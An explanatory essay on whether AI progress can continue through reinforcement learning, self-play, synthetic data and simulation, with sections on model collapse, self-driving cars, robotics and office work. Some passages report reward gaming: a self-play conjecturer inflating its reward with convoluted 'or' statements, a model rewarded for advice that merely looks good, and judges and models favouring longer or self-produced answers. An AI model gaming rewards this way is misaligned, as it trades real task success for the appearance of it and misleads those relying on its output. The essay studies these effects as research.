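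Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's evidence is thin. Ord estimated the slopes from only a few points on OpenAI's charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis. Better methods can also change the slope. Performance improved more than twice as fast with Khatri and colleagues' best recipe as with a common one, though at much smaller scales than o1. If a method doubled the slope in Ord's example, the required increase in computation would fall from 10,000 times to 100 times. Ord's figures therefore describe one early method reasonably well, but they are a weak basis for predicting where the gains from reinforcement learning will stop.

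Researchers also dispute what a company gains from the extra training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two freely available models on 48,000 mathematics problems. In mathematics, training usually raised the share of problems the models solved at the first attempt but lowered the share they solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training had made the models rely on their most successful strategies and abandon rarer ones that some problems needed.

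Training on mathematics raised Qwen's success on BoxNet, a planning task that the untrained model almost never solved, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent at the first attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024 attempts. It therefore widened the range of planning problems the model could solve. Cheng and colleagues also found that 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from 16 attempts by the untrained model, though some of those approaches may have been too rare to appear in so few attempts. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more reliable without making it able to do more, and a single success rate does not distinguish greater reliability from greater ability.

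### Telling a data limit from a computing limit

When a model stops improving, the cause could be too little data or too little computation. To find out which, researchers could train one version on the same text with ten times the computation, and another on ten times as much distinct text of the same quality with the original computation. If only one version improved, the limit would be whichever resource that version had more of.

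Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. A rough estimate from the corrected Chinchilla law is that doubling the number of parameters would have lowered the model's loss by about 0.017, while doubling the amount of text would have lowered it by about 0.007. Either change would have doubled the training computation, so Meta would have gained more from a larger model than from more text. Meta chose a small model because it cost less, not because it lacked data.

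The version of the test with more computation needs a new search for the best model size, number of epochs and weight decay. Without that search, Kim and colleagues would have mistaken the effect of badly chosen weight decay for a shortage of text. If the loss still levelled off after such a search, that would be strong evidence of a data limit, at least for known methods. Their experiment provides such evidence at 200 million tokens, but a test at the scale of today's leading models would cost far more.

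To test whether a shortage of problems limits reinforcement learning, researchers could train a model until its success rate levels off, then continue with new problems of the same kind and difficulty. If the success rate rose again, the supply of problems had been the limit. If it rose only with a larger model, the limit was computing. Khatri and colleagues repeated problems in their experiments, so their results fit either explanation.

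## Can a closed system produce data it can learn from?

If a model can run out of problems to practise on, it could write more. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways for a model to get its own training data: it can select from existing records, act in an environment and observe what happens, or generate the data entirely from what it already contains. Only the last makes a closed loop, a self-training process that takes in no outside information after it starts. A standard theorem seems to show that a closed loop can't learn anything, yet AlphaZero apparently learned chess in one.

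### The argument that it cannot

The theorem is the data processing inequality,

*I*(*Y*;*W*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*W*).

Suppose a learner wants to know *W*, such as whether a drug works, and has data *X* that came from *W*, such as the results of a trial. Let *Y* be anything made from *X* without looking at *W* again, such as a summary of the results or a model trained on them. Then *I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*), where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. So no processing of the data can make them more informative about *W*.

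Suppose that a drug is as likely to work as not, which is one bit of uncertainty, and that a trial gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The trial's result provides 0.53 bits of information about whether the drug works. A model could write a million realistic patient records based on that result, but together they would provide at most the same 0.53 bits. A second, independent trial would raise the total to 0.74 bits.

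AlphaZero, an apparent counterexample, started with little more than the rules of chess and ended with megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces. To apply the inequality, we have to define *W*. If *W* is the best move in every position, the rules already determine it, and someone with unlimited computing power could work it out from them. By this measure AlphaZero learned nothing, because there was no uncertainty about *W* to begin with.

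The conclusion is much the same if we measure information by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A short program produced AlphaZero's network, so by this measure the network contains little information, no matter how much disk space it takes up.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that both measures give the wrong answer here because these measures assume a learner with unlimited computation. For any real learner, having the rules of chess is very different from having the results of thousands of hours of computation on them.

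### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the learner's limits into account. Imagine sending someone a dataset *X* in as few bits as possible. You first send a program *P* that captures the patterns in the data, and then whatever details the program failed to predict. The program must run within a time limit *T*. The shortest total message has length

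*S*_T(*X*) + *H*_T(*X*) = min over *P* of { |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)] }.

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, *P*(*X*) is the probability it gives to the data, and E is an average over the datasets that the source might produce. *S*_T, which Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity, is the length of the best program. It measures how much structure a learner with that much computation can extract. *H*_T, called time-bounded entropy, is the length of the rest of the message and measures what still looks random to that learner.

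A million alternating 0s and 1s have very little time-bounded entropy or epiplexity, while English text has a good deal of both. A million coin tosses have a million bits of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program can do better than giving heads and tails equal odds on each toss.

Both quantities depend on the time limit. The generators used in cryptography can stretch a 256-bit key into a million bits that look like coin tosses. With unlimited time, a reader could try every key and then describe the million bits using only the right one. No feasible program can do this, so for a reader with limited time the output has almost a million bits of entropy. Here computation has created apparent randomness, and Finzi and colleagues tested whether it can also create learnable structure.

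### Three cellular automata

They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells and ran each rule on them for 48 steps. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens of these pairs for each rule.

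| Rule | New value of a cell | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low | Soon finished |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Low | High | No progress |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | High | Medium | Steady progress |

Rule 15 moves the row one place to the right and flips every value at each step. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the model only has to learn that the row has moved 48 places. Rule 30 mixes the cells so thoroughly that the model finds no pattern it can use. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A model can learn these shapes and predict much of the final row without working through all 48 steps.

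The three programs are about equally short and take the same amount of computation, so computing more does not by itself produce data worth learning from. The structure available to learn also depends on the learner. When Finzi and colleagues gave a model enough computation to work through rule 54 step by step, it apparently switched to doing so, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly. The shapes had been useful only as a shortcut, like knowledge of chess openings, which a player who could search the whole game would not need.

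Rearranging existing data can also help. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, and others with the final position first. Working backwards from the final position is harder, and the models trained that way had a higher loss. But they learned more structure and were better at judging which side was ahead in a new position.

Epiplexity measures the amount of structure in data, and Finzi and colleagues warn that this structure may be irrelevant to a given task. The structure also adds no facts about a world the learner has not observed. Suppose somebody secretly picks one of the 256 rules. Simulating all 256 on a computer for years would not narrow down the choice. Seeing one random row of 64 cells and the row that follows it would almost always identify the rule, because the first row is very likely to contain all eight patterns.

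### A language model that sets its own exercises

Computer programs suit a closed loop because their rules are exact and running one shows what it does. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write and solve its own programming exercises. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden.

For example, a program might double every number in a list and then sort the list. In the first kind of exercise, the model gets the program and the input [3, 1] and has to predict the output, [2, 6]. In the second, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it, either [3, 1] or [1, 3]. In the third, it gets a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

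Each round has four steps:

1. As the proposer, the model looks at some of its earlier exercises and writes new ones that differ from them.
2. A code executor, which simply runs Python programs, computes the outputs. It rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different results when run twice.
3. As the solver, the same model attempts the exercises, and the executor checks its answers.
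4. Training rewards both roles. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If the solver succeeds in a share *r* of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − *r*, but it earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails.

An exercise that the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns the proposer 0.875, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. The only exercise Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

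Self-play improved a version of Qwen2.5 that has 7 billion parameters and specialises in code. Its average score on coding tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent. Its score on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although self-play used only coding tasks. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Larger models gained more. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for 7 billion and 13.2 points for 14 billion.

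"Absolute zero" describes only the self-play stage, because Qwen had already trained on an enormous amount of human text and code. The gains from self-play depended heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points from the same method, compared with 4.5 from training on human problems. Some of Qwen's improvement in mathematics may therefore have come from learning to use knowledge from its earlier training.

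### Fifteen rounds of R-Zero

A longer experiment with R-Zero, another self-play method from 2025, was less encouraging. In R-Zero, one model writes mathematics questions and another answers them. There is no code executor. Instead, the solver answers each question several times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. The questioner's reward is highest when about half of the answers match the most common one.

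In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. To measure how much new material each round produced, they trained a small language model on the previous round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the new ones. This difference, which they call learnable information gain, is close to zero when a round resembles the one before.

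The gain reached zero at round 3, and accuracy peaked at round 4. Wang and colleagues say the decline began at round 9, although by round 8 accuracy was already almost five points below its peak. They tested five of the models on the same 500 problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | Correct per attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
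| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

By the end, the model was making more mistakes and had fewer ways of solving each problem. The training method helps to explain this, because it treated the model's most common answer as correct. A vote can't correct a mistake that most attempts share, and training on the most common answer makes the model more likely to give it again.

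Voting does not fully explain the decline, because performance also rose, plateaued and fell in the other methods that Wang and colleagues ran for 15 rounds, including Absolute Zero, which uses a code executor. R-Diverse, a method designed to keep the questions varied, eventually declined too. Its paper, *R-Diverse* (2026), had reported steady improvement over five rounds, while R-Zero fell from 49.1 to 42.9 on the same tests. Five rounds were evidently too few to show whether the improvement would last.

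Information gain measures how new the material is, so a round that produced gibberish could count as a gain, since a small model would also find gibberish hard to predict. Only epiplexity, which is harder to estimate, is meant to separate structure from noise. Information gain still gave a useful warning in these experiments, falling to a low level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues used it to stop training early and then added problems from outside, which raised the average mathematics score by a further 2.1 points.

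### Why the loops stall

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play loops produce more data without adding more to learn. They think a lasting loop needs asymmetry between its roles, capacity that grows, and information from outside the loop.

Setting a problem and checking the answer can be much easier than solving it. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and ask somebody else to find the factors. A weak proposer can therefore train a stronger solver. But the solver's progress must also improve the proposer and the checker, or the problems will become too easy and the checks unreliable.

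Capacity has to grow because a model with a fixed size and fixed computing time can absorb only a limited amount of structure. The system also has to seek outside information suited to its current weaknesses, which means the loop is no longer closed. For example, it could find documents about a subject where it keeps failing and write problems based on them.

Liu and colleagues support their diagnosis with small experiments on the kind of exercises used in Absolute Zero. The epiplexity of the exercises fluctuated during self-play rather than rising steadily. Exercises that asked for a whole program contained much more learnable structure than those that asked for an input or an output. These results fit the diagnosis, but Liu and colleagues did not build a loop with all three features to see whether it would keep improving. They also acknowledge that epiplexity is a new measure that few researchers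 have tested.

There is separate evidence that outside material makes a loop's problems more varied. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had language models invent 1,000 queries without any examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of query they had produced. The most varied model, DeepSeek-V4, produced the equivalent of 12 kinds, while a collection of only 175 existing examples contained 20. When the prompts drew on that whole collection, the generated queries covered 29 kinds. This suggests that a loop given a little outside information can produce more variety than that information contains, but that a loop given none may struggle to produce varied problems.

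### A loop that ran for 200 rounds

One loop has run for much longer without declining. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) began with 3,323 mathematics problems written in the formal language Lean and tried to solve as many as possible. Their system has three roles, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

The conjecturer writes an easier problem related to an unsolved one. The solver makes eight attempts to prove each of the two, and Lean checks the proofs. The guide scores the easier problem for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward is highest for problems that are hard but solvable, and it is multiplied by the guide's score, so a hard but irrelevant problem gets little reward.

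After 200 rounds and 6.3 million attempted proofs, the self-play system had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters could solve with four attempts per problem. The system's total can't fall, because it includes every problem solved at any point, but the solver's current success rate also rose steadily. The system eventually solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning left unsolved.

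Bailey and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones it needed to keep improving. Without the guide, the conjecturer learned to earn rewards with long, convoluted statements. More than 80 per cent of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original problems. The solver had more problems to train on but solved fewer of the original ones. When the conjecturer could not see the unsolved problems and had no guide, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. When the conjecturer could see them but did not learn, the solver soon mastered everything the conjecturer wrote.

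In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat the drift towards artificially complex theorems as a general problem and propose steering the conjecturer towards a more diverse set. The guide made a modest difference to the final result. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1 per cent of the problems with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it, and they advise caution about differences smaller than 1.1 points.

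The experiment counts against part of Liu and colleagues' diagnosis, because the loop avoided decline for 200 rounds while the model stayed the same size and received no new problems from outside. But the system was not fully closed. The original problems came from human mathematics and continued to steer the conjecturer towards problems worth working on. The researchers also rewrote the guide's instructions after finding faults in the generated problems. And with an estimated ceiling of 67 per cent, the loop would still reach a plateau, leaving about a third of the problems unsolved even with unlimited computation.

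### Model collapse

Self-play methods train models on selected data. But much of the worry about synthetic data comes from experiments without selection, in which each model trains on the previous model's unfiltered output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that such models represent the original data less and less accurately, which they called model collapse.

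When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain bird, and that a model which has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand sentences for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none does, neither the successor nor any later model can learn of the bird. Over many generations, the variety shrinks until every sentence is the same. According to Shumailov and colleagues, errors can also arise because a model cannot represent the data exactly or because training does not find the best settings.

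Researchers trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. When asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, but the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

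Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that new text on the internet is added to old text rather than replacing it. They trained series of small models on simple children's stories. Later models got worse when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but did as well as the first or slightly better when the new stories were added to the originals and all the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the original stories.

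A simple mathematical model, in which each generation fits a straight line to noisy data, shows why. Suppose the first generation's error is 1. If each new dataset replaces the last, every later generation adds another 1. If all the data accumulate, the *i*th generation adds at most 1/*i*², because its new data are a shrinking share of the total, and the total error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each generation discards the original data but generates a larger synthetic dataset than the last, the *i*th generation adds 1/*i*.

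| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with ever more synthetic data | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Keeping the original data therefore stops errors from piling up, though none of the later models in this calculation is better than the first. In the experiments, models that generated pictures of faces were a partial exception. They got slowly worse even with all the data, and stopped drawing details such as glasses.

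Later research seems to disagree about whether this solves the problem. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can halt a model's progress, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, so each generation may need fresh real data. Much of the disagreement comes from how collapse is defined. *Position* (2025), a critique of this research, counts eight definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model has collapsed if its error keeps growing from one generation to the next, while the 0.1 per cent result is about whether extra data still improve a model. Both results can be true, because a model's error could stop growing across generations and still not fall with extra data.

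Training only on synthetic data does not always cause model collapse, although *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in that case. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a theoretical study of how language passes between generations of learners, finds that training on generated data can settle into a stable, well-structured dataset. Selection also changes the result. AlphaZero improved by training only on its own games, because the rules of chess determined which side had won each one.

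### What a closed loop can extend

A closed system can learn more about anything that its rules and starting data already determine. This includes proofs, computer programs and strategies for games, where answers are hard to find but a computer can check them.

Existing records also contain facts that nobody has noticed. Galileo marked Neptune in his notebooks in 1612 and took it for a star, more than 230 years before astronomers identified it as a planet. A language model's training data probably contain many overlooked facts, and a model that practised reasoning in a closed loop could find some of them. Under the data processing inequality, a model can't extract more information than the data contain, but it may have extracted far less than that so far.

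Practice is less reliable where answers can't be checked exactly. If a model practises writing essays or legal advice with no outside input, another language model has to judge the results. Yu and colleagues tested such judges on pairs of answers in which the worse one was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the better answer only 36 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Explicit criteria for each question raised this to 75 per cent. A model trained on judgements made without these criteria would mostly learn to write longer and more confident answers.

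However long it runs, a closed system cannot learn facts that its rules and data do not determine, such as whether an untested drug works or what customers will pay for a new product. It can still work out which observation would be most informative, so it will need fewer observations once it can make them.

A closed system also cannot correct a mistake that all its data share. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists believed that human cells had 48 chromosomes. A system trained only on their writing could have practised genetics problems indefinitely and become very good at them, but it would have kept using the wrong number. Biologists found the correct number, 46, by preparing cells better and counting again.

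## Does digital training carry over to real work and the physical world?

The skills a system learns by practising in a data centre might transfer to the outside world. Even if they don't, the same learning algorithm might be useful when developers run it again on new data from a hospital or a factory.

In the self-play experiments, practice at coding improved some models' mathematics, but skills carry over less well between less similar tasks. Reed gives the example of Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Anthropic's model Claude writes persuasively about it but plays it poorly, because its training rewarded advice that looks good rather than plans that win.

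### The case for portable learning algorithms

In his Forethought analysis, Davidson concedes that skills transfer badly but hopes that the learning algorithm will transfer better. He points out that the transformer, which researchers designed for text, also works for images, sound and controlling robots, much as AlphaZero's algorithm worked for several board games. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, yet people also use it to learn medicine and string theory.

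Humans did not evolve to do physics, but an AI company could deliberately aim for transfer. Davidson suggests developing a learning method on coding and mathematics, then testing it on the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, government IT systems and a few real-world tasks. The company would keep revising the method until it worked on all of them. He thinks a method that worked on such different digital tasks would probably work on physical ones too.

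These precedents show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but Davidson's plan depends on it working there with little data. When Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tried the transformer on photographs in 2020, it did slightly worse than older networks of similar size after training on 1.3 million pictures. It overtook them only with far larger collections, of up to 300 million. The older networks needed less data because their design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. Better training methods later removed much of the transformer's disadvantage, but the example still shows that an assumption that suits a field can take the place of data. The assumption that the same input always produces the same output suits computer programs, but it might slow down a system learning to deal with customers.

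Human learning is a better precedent, since people learn new trades from few examples. But it developed in a physical world full of noise and danger and then proved useful for abstract subjects, whereas Davidson's argument needs an algorithm developed through digital training to work in the physical world.

Reed doubts that researchers in an isolated data centre could choose the right algorithm, because they would lack the varied real problems that learners faced during evolution. If method A learns programming faster than method B, the researchers will keep A, though B might be much better at learning to sell insurance.

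Davidson can reply that the data centre would not be isolated, and that researchers can make digital tasks more like real ones. They could delay the results, add errors to the data, or include simulated colleagues who change their minds. This answers much of Reed's objection, provided the researchers know which features of real work matter.

### Seventeen years of driving

Driving is a good test because one company has published its mileage for years. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). By November 2017, when Waymo first put cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, it had recorded 4 million self-driven miles, a distance that would take an average American almost 300 years to drive (Waymo, 2017). A year later, it was simulating 10 million miles a day and had simulated nearly 7 billion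 in total (Waymo, 2018).

Waymo's fleet did not complete its first million miles without a human driver until early 2023, even though the company could by then draw on tens of millions of road miles and tens of billions of simulated ones (Waymo, 2023). The driverless total then doubled about every five months, reaching 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. In March, Waymo (2026) reported 4 million miles a week, a rate at which the cars cover another million in under two days.

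A shortage of simulated miles therefore can't explain the slow start. Weaker AI at the time explains some of it, and a company starting today would have better tools. Axios reports that the early cars used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, and that Waymo gradually moved to fewer, larger ones.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on safety. They compare the development of self-driving cars with AlphaZero's self-play. Better software allowed the cars to drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data, which improved the software again. AlphaZero completed a similar process in hours. Driving took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the one before. That count must include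 work before Google's project.

A calculation shows how much driving it takes to demonstrate safety. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance that they would cover *n* miles without a death would be about

e^(−*rn*), with *r* = 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile.

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is ln 20 / *r*, or about 250 million miles. A company would have to drive that far without a single death before it could say, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that its cars were less deadly than human drivers. In August 2021, Waymo's cars were driving about 100,000 miles a week in San Francisco (Waymo 2021). Driving 250 million miles would take 48 years at that rate, and 14 months at 4 million miles a week.

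A better learning algorithm would not shorten this test, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the car learned to drive. Evidence about injuries arrives sooner, because they are much more common than deaths. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles. Many of the miles behind Waymo's figures were therefore driven by earlier versions of the system.

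A system that performs well on average can also fail in particular situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had suspended freeway rides, made corrections and gradually brought the service back from late July. According to Sataua, the company said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Testing a correction can still take months, since the cars had been back on freeways for little more than three months when regulators concluded that the problem remained.

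Waymo's rivals Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are trying a quicker approach, using a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that such systems alone could not meet its safety standard, though it has a commercial interest in persuading regulators that its own slower approach is necessary. Tesla said in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving. Even if Tesla matched Waymo's safety record with far fewer driverless miles, that would not prove that a car can learn from little data, because Tesla also trains on video from its customers' cars.

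### What a simulator has to learn first

Early driving simulators often replayed a recorded journey. If the simulated car braked or swerved, the recorded traffic did not react. Waymo now simulates traffic that does, which matters for training a car to merge or avoid a collision.

Waymo's newest simulator can also show situations its fleet has never encountered. Waymo (2026) adapted it from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can ask for a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road, and the simulator generates both camera images and matching readings from lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance. They can also rerun a recorded drive to see what might have happened if the car had not given way.

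This reduces how much data Waymo's own cars have to collect, but the simulator still learned from real-world footage that other people recorded. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that accurate simulation generally takes a lot of real-world data. Chess is an exception because its complete rules fit on a few pages. Nobody has a complete list of rules for how pedestrians behave, so a simulator has to learn their behaviour from recordings.

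Ordinary driving recordings also contain few reckless manoeuvres, so a simulator trained on them has little data on what happens when a car mounts a kerb or cuts across three lanes. A system learning by trial and error will attempt these manoeuvres, so the simulator is least reliable when the learner makes its worst mistakes.

How often each situation occurs is a separate question. A car's crash rate per mile is

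*R* = *f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂ + *f*₃*c*₃ + …,

where each *f* is how often a situation arises per mile and each *c* is the chance that the car crashes in it. If the car meets a junction with broken traffic lights once every 100,000 miles and crashes there once in 1,000 times, that situation adds one crash per 100 million miles. A good simulator can estimate *c*, and practice in it can reduce *c* even for elephants. But *f* has to come from observing roads, and a situation that nobody thought to simulate adds nothing to the estimate, however often it causes crashes.

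The power cut that put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco in December 2025 may have been one such situation. According to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, as programmed, and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before proceeding. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer, and cars stood at the junctions with their hazard lights blinking. A simulation of one car at one dark junction could have gone perfectly, because the trouble came from many cars needing the same few people at once. Engineers could easily have simulated that too if they had thought of it.

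Waymo concludes that there is "no substitute" for driving with nobody in the car, because simulations and human supervisors can hide problems that arise in unfamiliar situations. That is a good reason to keep testing on roads, but it doesn't establish how many miles a car must drive before the remaining testing can be done in simulation.

### What robots can learn without robots

Simulation works best for robots when the physics is simple. Several research groups have used simulation to train four-legged robots to walk, then sent them over rough ground outdoors. The researchers randomly vary the friction, weight and motor strength during training so that the real robot resembles one more variation. Gripping objects is harder to simulate because small errors in modeling contact can determine whether a cup slips. In 2019, OpenAI gave a robotic hand the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated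 practice with a Rubik's Cube. The real hand completed the moves for the hardest scrambles in about one of every five attempts.

For robots learning household tasks, the variety of demonstrations has mattered more than the number of hours. In work presented in 2025, Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers. A robot's success in unfamiliar places improved roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects it had trained on, but more demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people then collected enough varied demonstrations in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90 per cent of the time at two tasks in new surroundings.

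The company Physical Intelligence found something similar in 2025 when it trained a model called π0.5 to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household work, but over 97 per cent of the examples in the first stage came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot and pictures from the web. With data from about 100 homes, the model did almost as well in an unfamiliar home as a version that had trained in that home.

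In November 2025, the start-up Generalist reported that it had 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data, growing by 10,000 hours a week, and that its models' errors fell predictably as the data grew. This is still a small dataset by the standards of language models. A person reading aloud gets through about 12,000 tokens an hour, so reading Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would take 1.25 billion hours, over 4,000 times as long as Generalist's recordings. The comparison is rough, because an hour of video contains much more information than an hour of speech.

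Video of people can fill some of the gap. In *EgoScale* (2026), researchers at Nvidia and several universities trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video with labelled hand movements. Each doubling of the amount of video reduced the model's prediction error by about the same amount. Training on the video, followed by a short stage on matched human and robot data, raised a robotic hand's average success rate by 54 per cent over a version without the video training. Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses, so the robot still has to learn how hard to press from touch.

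Simulation can also increase the supply of robot training data. Nvidia reported in 2025 that it had generated 780,000 simulated movements in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of demonstrations. It said that adding them to real data improved its GR00T N1 model's performance by 40 per cent over real data alone.

These results support Davidson's view that a new task can require surprisingly little robot data. But the methods reduced the need for that data by substituting other records of the physical world or by extending real demonstrations. The results are evidence that broad physical experience transfers between tasks and machines, not that an algorithm perfected on coding problems would learn to fold towels quickly.

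### Office work and research judgement

Records of office work can mislead a program trained on them, even though such work already happens largely on computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes a hospital program made by Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That input predicts sepsis very well in old records, but on a ward the prescription comes only after the doctor has recognised the problem.

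Epoch AI has tested language models on its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Epoch researcher Anson Ho tested which of his tasks AI could do, and it failed all of them. The group then built a broader set of tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require a model to gather context and use tools. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on the marking scheme.

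A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The newer Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

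The comparison between Fable and Astra supports Reed, because benchmark scores showed no difference between them despite a 17-point gap at work. The rise from 65 to 82 per cent within weeks supports those who expect the gap between AI and employees to close soon, if the two rounds of marking are comparable. But a model can have a high average and still produce no finished work of acceptable quality. For example, a model that meets each of a report's ten separate requirements 82 per cent of the time will meet all ten only 14 per cent of the time.

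Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A system that practised office work by grading itself could therefore reinforce bad habits that its grading failed to detect.

Models seem particularly weak at choosing what to research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this using proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers reported strong confidence, and a model has to say which proposal in each pair they preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the researchers' preferences 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60 per cent of the time.

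With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40 and 60 per cent about nineteen times in twenty, so even the best result was hard to distinguish from luck. The labels record experts' preferences, not which projects would have succeeded, so a model's choices could in principle differ from theirs and be right, but a score this close to chance is no evidence of that.

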